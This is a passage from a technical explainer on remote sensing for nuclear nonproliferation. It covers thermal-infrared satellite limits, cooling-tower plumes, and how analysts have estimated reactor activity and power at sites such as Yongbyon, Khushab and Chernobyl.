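The radiation then has to cross the atmosphere. Water vapor and carbon dioxide absorb much of the infrared spectrum, but air is fairly transparent to thermal infrared wavelengths between about 8 and 14 micrometers. Objects at everyday temperatures radiate most strongly near 10 micrometers, and more than a third of the energy from a surface at 27 °C falls inside this window. Even within the window, humid air absorbs some of the radiation and emits some of its own.

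A telescope on the satellite focuses the radiation onto a detector, which turns it into an electrical signal. The instrument also glows in the infrared, so engineers chill the detector to keep that glow from swamping the signal. Software on the ground converts the signal into an amount of radiation, using the sensor's readings of a reference source at a known temperature. It then calculates how warm a perfect emitter would have to be to radiate that much, and corrects for the atmosphere and the ground's emissivity to get the land surface temperature. The emissivity usually comes from a map made with older images, which may predate a new roof.

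Zhang and von Hippel point out that the temperature difference between a building and its surroundings is usually more useful to analysts than the building's exact temperature. A roof and the field beside it lie under the same air, so an error in the atmospheric correction shifts both readings by about the same amount and mostly cancels out. An error in emissivity doesn't cancel, because the roof and the field are made of different materials.

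### Why thermal images are coarser than photographs

A telescope blurs every point into a small disk, which grows with wavelength and shrinks with a wider telescope. The smallest detail a satellite can distinguish on the ground is roughly 1.22 times the wavelength times the altitude, divided by the width of the telescope's opening.

From Landsat's altitude of 705 kilometers, a telescope 43 centimeters wide could in principle separate points one meter apart in visible light. Thermal infrared wavelengths are 20 times longer, so the same resolution would require a telescope 8.6 meters wide, wider than the main mirror of the James Webb Space Telescope.

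Zhang and von Hippel calculate that optics good enough for photographs with one-meter resolution would give thermal images with a resolution of about 20 meters. By the same reasoning, they suggest that American military satellites, whose photographs reportedly have 10-centimeter resolution, could have a thermal resolution as good as 2 meters. If so, governments have had far better thermal images than the public for decades.

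Landsat's thermal images have pixels larger than 20 meters because its designers wanted to survey whole continents cheaply. A telescope about 9 centimeters wide is enough for 100-meter pixels.

### Detecting a building smaller than a pixel

Many buildings of interest are smaller than a Landsat pixel, but the sensor can still register a building that is warm enough to raise the average for the whole pixel.

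Suppose a roof of area A and temperature T lies inside a pixel of area Ap, the rest of the pixel is ground at temperature Tb, and both have an emissivity close to 1. Each square meter of roof radiates about 6 watts more than a square meter of ground for every degree it is warmer, so the roof adds about 6 × A × (T − Tb) watts. The sensor records one value for the pixel, as though this extra power came evenly from the whole area.

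The detection threshold, ΔTth, is the smallest temperature difference that the sensor can tell from its background. Warming the entire pixel by that amount would add 6 × Ap × ΔTth watts. The roof has to add at least as much, and the sixes cancel:

A × (T − Tb) ≥ Ap × ΔTth

A roof of 1,000 square meters is about the size that Zhang and von Hippel estimate for Pakistan's centrifuge plant at Kahuta. If such a roof is 5 °C warmer than the ground, the left side equals 5,000 m²·°C. The table compares this value with the thresholds for several sensors. ASTER is a joint American and Japanese instrument launched in December 1999. The figures for ASTER and Landsat 5 and 7 come from Zhang and von Hippel.

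| Sensor | Pixel width | Detection threshold | Needed, in m²·°C | How much the roof warms its pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landsat 5 | 120 m | 0.5 to 1 °C | 7,000 to 14,000 | 0.35 °C |
| Landsat 7 | 60 m | 0.5 to 1 °C | 2,000 to 4,000 | 1.4 °C |
| ASTER | 90 m | 0.2 °C | 1,600 | 0.6 °C |
| Landsat 8 and 9 | 100 m | 0.4 °C required, about 0.05 °C achieved | 4,000 required, about 500 achieved | 0.5 °C |

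Landsat 5 would not detect the roof's heat, but the other sensors should. ASTER can detect a weaker heat source than Landsat 7 can, despite its larger pixels, because its detector is more sensitive.

The calculation assumes that the whole roof falls inside one pixel. If a square roof is centered where four pixels meet, each pixel receives only a quarter of the heat, or 1,250 m²·°C, which is too little for ASTER or Landsat 7 to detect. Even a very large building can have this problem if it is narrow. The hall of the Lanzhou diffusion plant is 600 meters long but only 60 meters wide, so it fills at most half of each Landsat 5 pixel along its length, and only a quarter if it straddles two rows. Zhang and von Hippel calculate that, to be detected, the hall would need a temperature difference from its surroundings two to four times that of a building that filled its pixels.

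On these figures, Landsat 8 and 9 should easily detect the 1,000-square-meter roof, since it warms the pixel by ten times the sensor's noise. But fields, parking lots and neighboring roofs often differ by several degrees for reasons unrelated to industry. The formula gives the minimum extra heat a sensor can detect. An analyst needs much more than that to attribute the heat to a plant, and better detectors have done little to change this.

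### What can make a cold building look warm

Differences in emissivity cause the most awkward error because they look the same to the sensor as differences in temperature. A surface emits 1.3 percent more radiation if it warms by one degree, or if its emissivity is 1.3 percent higher. Ordinary materials differ by more than that, and a 5 percent difference between a roof and the ground could produce a false temperature difference of almost 4 °C. Bare metal emits little and mostly reflects the cold sky, so a warm metal roof can look colder than a field. A new coat of paint may also change a building's apparent temperature from one year to the next.

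Zhang and von Hippel suggest using the wind to separate the two effects. Wind carries heat away from a roof and reduces a real temperature difference, but it leaves emissivity unchanged. An analyst can therefore compare images from a calm day and a windy one. If the building stands out equally in both, the roofing material is the more likely explanation.

Wind can greatly weaken a real signal. Suppose 50 watts of heat from indoors reaches each square meter of a roof. In calm air, a roof loses very roughly 11 watts per square meter for each degree it is warmer than its surroundings, so it would settle at about 4 or 5 °C above them. In a wind of five meters a second, the loss is closer to 30 watts per degree, and the difference falls below 2 °C. Wind probably had this effect at the Portsmouth diffusion plant. Its roofs were bright in a Landsat 5 image from March 1994 but much fainter in one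 from February 1991, when a brisk winter wind was blowing. Vapor from the cooling towers showed that the plant was running when the February image was taken.

Sunshine is a more common source of false positives. Landsat takes its routine images in mid-morning, when the sun has already warmed some surfaces more than others, because dry sand and dark roofs heat up quickly. Pabian illustrates the problem with three Landsat thermal images: the reprocessing plant at Yongbyon, the centrifuge plant there, and a walled triangle of sand at the American naval base at Coronado, near San Diego. The triangle, once a Navy bombing target, contains no machinery, but in the thermal image it has a hot center that fades toward the edges, much like the two North Korean plants.

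Pabian still thinks heat from indoors is the more likely explanation for the warm spots at Yongbyon. That seems reasonable for the centrifuge plant, where sharper photographs showed cooling units. But the shape of the warm spot doesn't support this explanation, since an empty patch of sand produced the same shape.

Image processing can make an evenly warm surface look hottest at its center. The US Geological Survey distributes thermal images from Landsat 8 and 9 with 30-meter pixels, although the sensors record 100-meter ones, so each measurement becomes about 11 pixels in the file. The usual method, cubic convolution, calculates each new pixel from the 16 nearest original ones. This blends a few coarse squares into a smooth gradient, whose peak may be warmer than anything the sensor measured. If a roof appears to get steadily warmer toward the middle, the pattern may therefore come from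 the resampling. It is safer to display the original measurements as blocks and count how many of them the building covers.

### Clouds, seasons and night

On an overcast day the sensor measures the cloud tops instead of the ground. Thin cloud and haze can be worse because the image still looks usable. They block part of the radiation from below and usually make the ground appear colder, sometimes over only part of a site.

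Landsat 8 and 9 each return to the same place every 16 days, so together they provide an image about every eight days, or roughly four a month. If clouds obscure half of these at random, about one month in 16 will have no usable image. Gaps are longer in a rainy season. This schedule suits a steam plant or a reactor that stays warm for weeks, but it can easily miss a process that runs for two days.

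Analysts also need to compare images from different months, but surface temperatures vary with the season. A roof at 30 °C in July may be cooler than the fields around it, while the same roof at 5 °C in January may be the warmest surface in the valley. *Enhancing Understanding of Yongbyon Through Thermal Imagery*, from Beyond Parallel, a project of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, uses 29 Landsat 8 and 9 images from January 2022 to March 2024. The analysts converted the images to land surface temperatures, normalized each one by rescaling it to remove the effect of the season, and laid the results over sharp photographs.

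A common way to normalize a temperature is to subtract the scene's average and divide by its standard deviation, which measures how much temperatures vary across the scene. Suppose a January scene averages −5 °C with a standard deviation of 3 °C. A roof at 5 °C then scores 3.3, which is unusual. If a July scene averages 31 °C with a standard deviation of 4 °C, the same roof at 30 °C scores −0.25, slightly below average.

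However, the score also depends on everything else in the image. On a sunny day, bare fields and shaded slopes differ widely in temperature, which increases the standard deviation and lowers the roof's score even if the plant is giving off just as much heat. Normalization also can't correct for a roof that absorbs more sunlight than its neighbors. Beyond Parallel found that the roofing and the shape of the valley complicated its readings at Yongbyon, where the thermal images did not show some periods of known operation. Even a strong reading doesn't show whether a reactor is making plutonium or undergoing maintenance.

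Thermal images taken at night avoid much of the interference from solar heating. After sunset, sand and thin roofs lose the heat they absorbed from the sun, while running machinery keeps heating the roof above it. Pabian therefore recommends that future satellites take their thermal images at night. The hours before dawn are best, since concrete and water release stored heat slowly and may still be warm at midnight. Emissivity and wind can still cause errors at night.

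### Sharper thermal satellites

In 2000, the US Department of Energy launched the Multispectral Thermal Imager, a research satellite with a sharper thermal sensor. Its infrared pixels were about 20 meters wide, close to the figure that Zhang and von Hippel had calculated for good commercial optics. It recorded 15 bands of visible and infrared light, which helped researchers correct for the atmosphere and measure water temperatures accurately. No regular public supply of 20-meter thermal images followed.

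Later satellites improved the resolution by using shorter wavelengths. The atmosphere has another window in the mid-wave infrared, at about 3 to 5 micrometers. A given telescope can resolve details about two and a half times finer at 4 micrometers than at 10.

A surface at 27 °C emits only about 1 percent of its radiation in this band, or some 6 watts per square meter. Designers can compensate by having the detector add up several readings of the same strip of ground as the satellite passes over. The signal rises by about 4 percent per degree at 4 micrometers, compared with 1.5 percent at 10, so hot equipment stands out well. By day, though, the sunlight that a pale roof reflects in this band can rival the radiation it emits, so night images are even more valuable here than they are for Landsat.

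South Korea's KOMPSAT-3A, launched in March 2015, was the first satellite to offer mid-wave images with 5.5-meter pixels to outside analysts, and Pabian thought these images could have a profound effect on the field. The World Meteorological Organization's *KOMPSAT-3A* record still listed the satellite as operational in February 2026. Its successor, KOMPSAT-7, was launched on 1 December 2025. According to *KOMPSAT-7 (Korea Multi-Purpose Satellite-7) / Arirang 7*, an entry in the online satellite catalogue eoPortal, it also carries a mid-wave sensor, and its operators planned to finish calibrating it by the end of June 2026.

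The sharpest commercial thermal images come from SatVu, a British company that advertises a resolution of 3.5 meters by day or night. SatVu launched its first satellite, HotSat-1, in June 2023, but it stopped working after a fault that December, according to eoPortal. The company had no replacement in orbit for more than two years, and Beyond Parallel's analysts had to rely on Landsat instead.

HotSat-2 followed on 30 March 2026, according to WMO's *HOTSAT-2* record, which describes it as the second of seven planned satellites. It crosses the equator at about noon and midnight local time, so it can image a site both when the sun is strongest and at night. Commercial service began in June, according to SatNews' *SatVu Initiates Commercial Operations for HotSat-2 Thermal Satellite* (2026). HotSat-3 is now in orbit, and SatNews' *SatVu Releases HotSat-3 First Light Images as Thermal Demand Rises*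 (2026) announced its first images on 7 December.

The 1,000-square-meter roof that was lost inside a single Landsat pixel would cover about 80 pixels in a HotSat image. Each HotSat pixel covers only about 12 square meters, so even with a poor detection threshold of 2 °C, the sensor could detect a heat source whose area multiplied by its excess temperature is about 25 m²·°C. A 5-square-meter vent 10 °C warmer than its surroundings would give twice that.

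The extra detail also helps with errors that no detector can remove. An analyst can see whether the warmth comes from a row of vents, a pipe or a patch of sunlit ground. The analyst can also compare one part of a roof with another of the same material, so that differences in emissivity and sunshine largely cancel.

Most of the evidence for these satellites so far comes from SatVu and people working with its images. SatVu's *First light, real insight* (2026) reports that HotSat-2 imaged a Cuban refinery on 25 April, two days before the government announced its first products from domestic crude oil. A refinery is an easy target, however, because it has very hot equipment outdoors.

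A nuclear site is a harder test. At Stanford University, analysts and students compared HotSat-1's thermal images with ordinary photographs and other public information. Stanford HAI's *Thermal Satellite Imagery for the Detection and Monitoring of Nuclear Weapons* (2024) reports that this work confirmed that a dormant North Korean reactor was probably running again. SatVu also took a series of images of the experimental light water reactor (ELWR) at Yongbyon, which people already suspected was about to start. Both examples are encouraging, but neither required analysts to judge a reactor from thermal images alone. HotSat-1 also worked for only about six months, which was too short to measure how often its images would have been wrong.

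## Cooling-tower plumes and estimates of reactor power

When a reactor releases its heat through a cooling tower, a cloud of droplets usually forms over the tower, so an ordinary photograph may be enough to show that the reactor is running. For several years such a cloud was the best-known sign of North Korea's plutonium production. The size of the tower also sets a rough limit on the reactor's power, and therefore on how much plutonium it can make.

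### Why a wet tower makes a cloud

Most cooling towers are wet, meaning they cool water by evaporating some of it. Hot water pumped from the plant drips through packing that spreads it out while air rises past it. Evaporation takes heat from the remaining water, which collects in a basin and returns to the plant.

In a wet cooling tower, evaporation removes most of the heat. According to Zhang and von Hippel, warming a kilogram of dry air from 20 to 30 °C absorbs about 10 kilojoules. Keeping the air saturated (holding as much vapor as it can) as it warms requires evaporating another 12 grams of water, which absorbs 28 kilojoules more. A dry tower makes no cloud because the water stays behind metal walls, but Thermopedia, an engineering encyclopedia, estimates that a dry tower needs at least three times the airflow for the same cooling.

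Towers also differ in how they move the air. A natural-draft tower is a hollow chimney tens of meters high, in which air rises because it is warmer and lighter than the air outside. A mechanical-draft tower is lower and has large fans on top, usually one for each of several cells.

Water vapor is invisible, and the white plume, often called steam, consists of droplets two or three thousandths of a millimeter across. The air leaves the packing almost saturated and cools slightly as it rises, so some vapor condenses inside the tower. More condenses outside as the warm, damp air mixes with cool air, for the same reason that breath is visible on a cold morning. Mixing at first reduces the air's capacity to hold vapor faster than it reduces the air's moisture. Further mixing with drier air evaporates the droplets, and the plume disappears.

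Zhang and von Hippel describe the point where this happens with a critical dilution ratio:

Rd = (To − Ti) / (Tc − Ti)

Here To is the temperature of the air leaving the tower, Ti is the temperature of the outside air, and Tc is the temperature of the mixture when it is only just saturated. Rd is the difference between the air's temperature and that of its surroundings at the tower's mouth, divided by the same difference where the cloud ends. In the paper's example, saturated air leaves at 25 °C and meets outside air at 8 °C and 70 percent humidity. This gives a Tc of about 14.7 °C, so Rd is 17 divided by 6.7, or roughly 2.5. The cloud therefore lasts until each cubic meter of tower air has mixed with outside air to fill about 2.5 cubic meters.

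In drier weather, Tc is closer to To, so Rd is smaller and the plume ends sooner. If the outside air is saturated, Tc equals Ti and the plume could in principle go on indefinitely.

### How far the plume reaches

Zhang and von Hippel applied this to the natural-draft towers at Tomsk-7, the Siberian plutonium complex. They assumed a tower 60 meters high and about 30 meters across the top, which released 0.3 megawatts of heat per square meter of its opening, or about 200 megawatts in all. They also assumed a wind speed of 4 meters a second and an outside air temperature of 20 °C.

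At 80 percent humidity, Rd was about 4, so the plume had to grow to four times its original cross-section before it disappeared. The distance it drifted before vanishing depended on how turbulent the air was. Meteorologists grade turbulence from A, when sun-heated ground stirs the air strongly, to F, when the ground is cooler than the air and there is little mixing.

| Humidity of outside air | Class A, such as a sunny afternoon | Class D, in between | Class F, such as early morning after a clear night |
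|---|---|---|---|
| 80 percent | 50 m | 200 m | 500 m |
| 50 percent | 20 m | 80 m | 200 m |

The reactor's power is the same throughout the table, yet the longest plume is 25 times as long as the shortest. In cold or humid air with little wind, plumes can extend for several kilometers. A long plume is therefore poor evidence of a powerful reactor. However, even the 20-meter plume would be enough to show that a large reactor is running, since it would span 20 pixels in an image with one-meter pixels.

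### What the photographs showed

A Corona satellite photographed Tomsk-7 on 15 September 1971 at a resolution of about 1.8 meters. The picture shows six towers that probably served a 1,200 MWt reactor and eight that probably served a 1,900 MWt reactor. Vapor is clearly visible in the mouths of some towers, and thinner plumes partly obscure them from above. Over some towers, hardly any cloud extends beyond the rim. An analyst looking only for long white trails could have missed operating towers.

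The plumes at Khushab, Pakistan's plutonium-production site in Punjab, were much fainter. Its first reactor has a mechanical-draft tower, and in an IKONOS image from February 2000 Zhang and von Hippel could barely see vapor over some of the vents. They took this as confirmation that the reactor was running. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IKONOS Imagery of the Plutonium Production Reactor at Khushab* describes a Landsat 7 thermal image from July 1999 as inconclusive.

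The first public sign that Pakistan's second reactor at Khushab was operating was slight. In *Steam Emitted From Second Khushab Reactor Cooling Towers*, Brannan (2010) pointed to an image from 31 December 2009 in which something like steam distorted the view of a few fan blades. In drier seasons, analysts may not see even that much vapor. According to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Khushab Update September 2017* (2017), it was difficult to judge whether the reactors were active because the dew point was low, meaning that the air was too dry for vapor to condense easily.

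Israel's Dimona reactor is even harder to monitor by its plume because it stands in a desert and its mechanical-draft tower has only two vents. The dry air could leave little or no plume even at full power, so Zhang and von Hippel expected that it would be difficult to verify a shutdown with commercial images. Operators elsewhere could eliminate the plume by mixing in enough outside air to reduce the exhaust's humidity by about 10 percent, but the tower would lose much of its cooling capacity unless the outside air was already very dry.

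A missing plume is better evidence that a plant is not operating when another plant nearby has a plume. An IKONOS image of the Lanzhou diffusion plant from 5 February 2000 shows no vapor over its two rows of eight cooling cells, but it does show vapor plumes from a coal-fired plant. Zhang and von Hippel concluded that the diffusion plant was not operating. The coal plant's plumes strengthen that conclusion because they show that plumes could form that morning.

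Snow can hide a plume from an ordinary camera because both are white. At infrared wavelengths of about 1.6 and 2.2 micrometers, the plume's droplets still reflect sunlight strongly while snow looks dark, so even Landsat's coarse images can distinguish the two. Thermal infrared sensors can also detect a plume over snow. They register the droplets rather than the invisible vapor, because the atmosphere above absorbs most of the vapor's radiation.

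A plume confined to the mouth of a Tomsk-7 tower would cover about 700 square meters and be about 14.5 °C warmer than the ground, giving a product of about 10,000 m²·°C. This is well above the detection thresholds of Landsat 7 and ASTER but within the uncertain range for Landsat 5. Landsat 5 is not sensitive enough for smaller reactors. The Carnegie Endowment compared thermal images of a 60 MWt research reactor at Brookhaven, New York, from one day when it was running and one when it was not, and found no convincing difference between them.

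### The tower at Yongbyon

Outside observers learned to look first at the single cooling tower of North Korea's 5 MWe reactor. The agreement that had frozen the reactor since 1994 collapsed in 2002. Close-ups in the Institute for Science and International Security's *March 2003 Satellite Photos of Yongbyon Facilities* (2003) show that a plume had appeared at the tower since February, indicating that the reactor was now working.

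According to The Japan Times' *Mystery surrounds shutdown*, vapor was rising from the tower on 7 January 2005 but not on 7 April, and South Korea said it believed the reactor was off. This was worrying because North Korea might have shut it down to unload fuel for reprocessing. An American official suggested that the reactor might instead have broken down, or that North Korea might be bluffing. It was not possible to tell from the photographs which explanation was correct.

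By September, vapor was rising from the cooling tower again. China Daily's *Photos released of activity at N.Korean reactor sites* (2005) quotes the Institute for Science and International Security as concluding, "This plume indicates that the reactor is operating." The institute could be fairly confident of this because a cold reactor would send no heat to the tower. But the plume did not show the reactor's power level or what North Korea planned to do with the fuel.

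North Korea shut down the Yongbyon reactor again in 2007 under a disarmament deal with five other countries, including the United States. The reactor's cooling tower was useful to destroy because it was well known. *NORKS Will Blow Up Cooling Tower* (Arms Control Wonk, 2008) quotes the journalist Glenn Kessler, who wrote that wisps of vapor appeared in most satellite photographs of the site and that American officials wanted a striking image of North Korea giving up its program. *Yongbyon cooling tower demolished* (World Nuclear News, 2008) reports that North Korea handed over a list of its nuclear activities on 26 June 2008, and that the United States began removing the country from its list of state sponsors of terrorism. North Korea blew up the tower the next day while television crews filmed.

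North Korea's 5 MW reactor could run without its cooling tower. In April 2013 North Korea announced that it would restart the reactor, and instead of rebuilding the tower, it connected the cooling system to a river pump house built for the adjacent new experimental light water reactor. 38 North's *North Korea Restarting Its 5 MW Reactor* (2013) notes that the Syrian copy of this reactor also had a river pump house instead of a tower.

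That August, 38 North's analysts saw white steam coming from the building that houses the reactor's turbines. They judged that the generating system was about to start and that the reactor was operating or close to it. They also noted that tower vapor could no longer be used as an indicator because the reactor was now cooled with river water.

North Korea demolished the cooling tower to show that it was disarming, but this also made it harder for outsiders to tell when the reactor was running again. Steam from the turbine building was a less reliable sign than the tower's plume. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Increased Activity at the Yongbyon Nuclear Site* reports no steam in two images from November and December 2013, although water flowing into the river suggested that the reactor was running. 38 North's *Nuclear Safety Problems at North Korea’s Yongbyon Nuclear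 Facility?* (2014) describes a new pipe that carried steam and hot water from the turbines straight to the river, which may be one reason no steam was visible.

### From plumes and fans to megawatts

Heat from the plant produces the plume, so researchers have tried to use the plume's volume to calculate that heat. They first tried this under conditions far better than a satellite offers.

*Plant Vogtle cooling tower studies* (2000) describes tests at a nuclear power station in Georgia that supported work on the Multispectral Thermal Imager satellite. Researchers filmed plumes from three angles. Their volume estimates were usually 20 to 30 percent larger than those from their computer simulations, and one was twice as large. They concluded that the satellite would need a large, steady plume, two views of it and its shadow on the ground.

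In *Assessment of Mechanical Draft Cooling Tower Thermal Emissions from Visual Images* (2023), a team led from the Savannah River National Laboratory used eight cameras around a gas-fired power station's 12-cell cooling tower to measure 289 plumes. To estimate the power from each plume, they raised the exhaust air temperature in a computer model until the simulated plume was as large as the real one. The estimates averaged 343 megawatts, while the true value was 378 megawatts.

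Sobecki, Deschaine and d'Entremont (2024), in *Multi-Modal Machine Learning to Predict the Energy Discharge Levels*, reported errors ranging from almost zero to 118 percent for estimates from single plumes. Averaging 50 plumes reduced the error to about 4.5 percent. Much of the single-plume error came from the weather data. An error of 1 °C in the gap between the air temperature and the dew point changed the average result by 17 percent. With readings from six urban or military airports, the model gave 98 percent of the true average power, but with five more rural ones it gave 79 percent.

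Sobecki and colleagues then added a neural network, which accounted for more than 95 percent of the variation in power from plume to plume, compared with 36 percent for the earlier model alone. But they gave the network operating data from the plant, which nobody would have for a secret reactor.

Analysts therefore usually measure the cooling equipment instead. ASHRAE's *Cooling Towers*, an engineering handbook chapter, explains that a tower always releases whatever heat the plant sends to it. A bigger tower returns colder water but releases no more heat. Analysts can use a tower's size to estimate how much heat it could handle, but the reactor may be producing much less.

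The heat removed by a mechanical-draft tower can be estimated from the airflow through its fans. A fan 10 meters across that blows air out at 6 meters a second, roughly as in the Savannah River team's study, has an opening of about 79 square meters and moves some 470 cubic meters of air a second, or about 530 kilograms. In the weather that Zhang and von Hippel assumed for Tomsk-7 at 50 percent humidity, each kilogram would carry away roughly 80 kilojoules. One fan would then remove about 43 megawatts, and 12 would remove a little over 500, which is within the real tower's range of 400 to 700.

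The total heat removed is proportional to the number of fans and to the square of their diameter, so fans twice as wide remove four times the heat if the air leaves at the same speed. In an image with half-meter pixels, a one-pixel error in the width of a four-meter fan changes the heat estimate by about a quarter. Photographs do not show the air's speed or temperature, so an analyst has to assume both. Estimating a data center's heat output from its fans requires similar assumptions.

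A cruder method uses the area of the whole tower. *What is the Size of Khushab II?* (Cochran 2006) uses a figure of 0.093 to 0.116 megawatts per square meter from a Soviet engineer's book. Khushab's first reactor has an eight-cell tower about 58 meters long and 10 meters wide, which gives 54 to 67 megawatts. Cochran considered that consistent with a reactor of about 40 MWt, because Khushab's hot summers would make the tower less effective. The Institute for Science and International Security had estimated a capacity of 50 to 100 megawatts from the same equipment.

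These figures cannot easily be applied to other types of tower. The American tower sheds 0.4 to 0.7 megawatts per square meter of fan opening, more than three times the Soviet figure, partly because a fan covers only some of the cell beneath it. Applying the American figure to the whole area of the Khushab tower would give about 240 to 430 megawatts.

### The dispute over Khushab's second reactor

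In July 2006, Albright and Brannan of the Institute for Science and International Security reported in *Commercial Satellite Imagery Suggests Pakistan is Building a Second, Much Larger Plutonium Production Reactor* that the new reactor at Khushab could exceed 1,000 MWt, at least 20 times the power of the first. The institute calculated that the reactor could make more than 200 kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium a year, enough for 40 to 50 bombs.

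Pakistan had not yet built a cooling system for the reactor, so Albright and Brannan based their estimate on a round metal object inside the unfinished building. They measured it at about 5 meters across and took it to be the reactor vessel, the tank that holds the fuel and the heavy water. They assumed that Pakistan would use the space inside the vessel efficiently, and acknowledged that the result was uncertain.

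American officials disagreed. A State Department spokesman said that the reactor would be "over 10 times less capable." Jeffrey Lewis praised the discovery in *Pak Bomb Factory* (Arms Control Wonk, 2006), but wrote that he had spent a few days trying to repeat the calculation and did not think the images contained enough data for it.

Albright and Brannan replied in *Further Discussion of the New, Large Khushab Reactor* (2006) that the American production reactors at Savannah River, South Carolina, had vessels of about the same size. Those reactors started in the 1950s at a nominal power of about 300 MWt and within a decade were running at more than 2,000 MWt.

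Thomas Cochran, who directed the nuclear program at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed that a vessel's size was a good guide to power. But he argued that the ring was probably a radiation shield, and that a smaller vessel would go inside. He compared the ring with three heavy-water reactors whose dimensions were public.

| Reactor | Power | Width of vessel | Width of the structure around it |
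|---|---|---|---|
| NRX, Canada | 42 MWt | 2.7 m | 5.3 m, inside the concrete shield |
| Cirus, India | 40 MWt | 2.8 m | 4.7 to 5.4 m, iron shielding rings |
| Dhruva, India | 100 MWt | 3.7 m | About 6 m, reactor vault |

Albright and Brannan objected that builders normally make the vessel before the shielding. They had seen metal rings outside the building, which a crane later lifted in, and could find only one round object. Cochran answered that Dhruva's makers had built its vessel in a workshop, so a shield could easily be in place before the vessel arrived. He added that the ring looked thick and dark, like cast iron, whereas the Indian vessels were thin aluminum or stainless steel.

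Cochran had the better argument, because the Cirus rings matched the object at Khushab closely in size. He estimated the new reactor's power at 40 to 100 MWt. He also noted that the new building covered slightly less ground than Dhruva's, but this was weaker evidence, because he had already agreed with Albright and Brannan that a building's size is a poor guide to a reactor's power.

Cochran also proposed a test of the reactor's power. If Pakistan added a cooling tower with 8 to 16 cells of about 70 square meters each, that would be strong evidence for 50 to 100 MWt. At the Soviet rate, 1,000 MWt would take more than 120 such cells. Pakistan might instead choose another kind of cooling system. Cochran cited a large American power station with six towers, each 30 meters across. A 1,000 MWt reactor would need two towers of that size, and he doubted that Pakistan would build them.

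Pakistan built mechanical-draft towers. Patton (2012), in *Combining Satellite Imagery and 3D Drawing Tools for Nonproliferation Analysis*, used three-dimensional models made from satellite images to check whether power could be reliably estimated from the towers' horizontal area. This method gave 40 to 90 MWt for each of the three reactors then complete, and Patton used it to set an upper limit on their plutonium production. The result supports Cochran and the American officials.

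The gap arose mainly because Albright and Brannan mistook the ring for the vessel. But if power rises with a vessel's cross-section, enlarging NRX or Dhruva to a width of 5 meters gives only about 140 to 180 MWt. To reach 1,000 MWt, they also had to assume that Pakistan could run its reactor at much higher power for its size than Canada and India had run theirs, as the United States had done at Savannah River. Mistaking the ring for the vessel made the comparison with Savannah River seem natural.

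At 40 to 90 MWt, and with Albright and Brannan's assumption of 220 full-power days a year, the reactor would make roughly 8 to 18 kilograms of plutonium annually, enough for about two to four bombs at their figure of 4 to 5 kilograms each. Pakistan could raise the limit on power by adding cooling cells, but satellites would probably photograph the construction.

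## Warm water, heated roofs and melted snow

Many plants have no cooling tower for an analyst to measure. Most Soviet production reactors drew water from a lake or river and returned it warm, and every plant loses some heat through its roof. A thermal satellite image may show this heat, or an ordinary photograph may show where it has melted ice or snow.

The flow of cooling water depends on the reactor's power and on how much the operators let the water warm. Warming a kilogram of water by 1 °C takes about 4,200 joules, so a reactor that releases 1,000 megawatts of heat and warms its water by 15 °C needs about 16 cubic meters a second. A 30 MWt reactor, large enough to make about one bomb's worth of plutonium a year, needs about half a cubic meter a second for the same warming.

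### Ponds, lakes and rivers

Some reactors return their water to a cooling pond and draw it out again once it has cooled. The water enters at a discharge temperature Td and loses heat from its surface as it drifts toward the intake. Each square meter of surface loses K watts for every degree it is above Te, the temperature the pond would have if the plant were off. K is usually between 20 and 40 and increases with wind speed.

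Zhang and von Hippel work out the necessary area by dividing the pond into narrow strips. The heat that leaves a strip's surface equals the heat lost by the water passing beneath it. Adding up the strips from discharge to intake gives ln r = KA/F, where A is the pond's area and F is the power needed to warm the flow by one degree. The plant's waste heat, P, is F times the total temperature drop, ΔT. Combining the two gives the area per unit of heat:

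A/P = ln r / (KΔT), where r = (Td − Te) / (Ti − Te)

Ti is the temperature at the intake, so ΔT is Td − Ti. For the pond at the Chernobyl power station in Ukraine, they assume that water enters at 35 °C and leaves at 25 °C, that the pond would be at 20 °C without the added heat, and that K is 30. Then r is 3, and the pond needs about 3.7 square kilometers for each gigawatt of heat. Engineering handbooks give 2 to 8 square kilometers per gigawatt.

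Chernobyl's four reactors shed up to about 8 gigawatts of waste heat, which at this rate would need about 29 square kilometers of pond. The paper gives a calculated area of about 20 square kilometers, which roughly matches the satellite images but does not follow from its own inputs. Raising K to 40 would reduce the area to 22 square kilometers. An analyst estimating a plant's power from its pond's area would have at least this much uncertainty, and could be wrong by a factor of four if guided only by the handbook range.

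A pond is much better for showing whether a plant is running. Under the Chernobyl assumptions, a 30 MWt reactor needs about 11 hectares of water, which would cover about 11 Landsat 8 pixels. The surface would average about 9 °C above its natural temperature. Designers also want the warm water to spread across the top of the pond, where it cools fastest, and this helps detection because a thermal sensor can measure only the surface.

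Landsat 5 recorded the temperature of Chernobyl's pond on 22 April 1986, when the station was operating normally, and again on 8 May, twelve days after the accident, when the station was shut down. The comparison is unusually clean because the same sensor observed the same pond 16 days apart and analysts knew what had changed in between.

Timing matters in such a comparison because water cools slowly. A well-mixed pond 5 meters deep, with K at 30, takes about eight days to lose two-thirds of its extra heat. A pond that is still warm a few days after a reported shutdown is therefore poor evidence that the operators are lying.

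The plutonium complex at Ozersk in the Urals used a natural lake, Kyzyltash. Bhupendra Jasani and colleagues obtained two Landsat 5 images of it, which Zhang and von Hippel reproduce. Both show a plume of warm water running north along the lake's eastern edge. On 1 August 1987, the plume was up to 10 °C warmer than most of the lake. On 13 May 1993, it was larger and up to 15 °C warmer.

Three of Ozersk's five plutonium-production reactors were still in service in August 1987, but all five had reportedly shut down by the end of 1990. Zhang and von Hippel attribute the 1993 plume to reactors making tritium, a form of hydrogen used in nuclear weapons. The season may have contributed too, since cool water loses heat more slowly than warm water and a plume can spread farther in May than in August. Neither image could show what the reactors were making, so an analyst relying on the images alone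 might have concluded that Ozersk was making more plutonium in 1993 than in 1987.

Large reactors can warm a river or swamp over a wide area. An aircraft with a thermal sensor flew over the Savannah River Site in South Carolina while two reactors, each of more than 2,500 MWt, were discharging hot water into a swamp. The hot streams were about 4 kilometers long, covered more than half a square kilometer, and were at least 5 °C warmer than the nearby river.

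A large river can dilute a small reactor's heat until the temperature rise is too small for a civilian sensor to detect. Many rivers carry enough water to do this to a reactor that makes one bomb's worth of plutonium a year, so the lack of a warm patch in a river is weak evidence that there is no reactor. If a small pond beside a reactor stays at its natural temperature, however, that is fairly strong evidence that the reactor is off.

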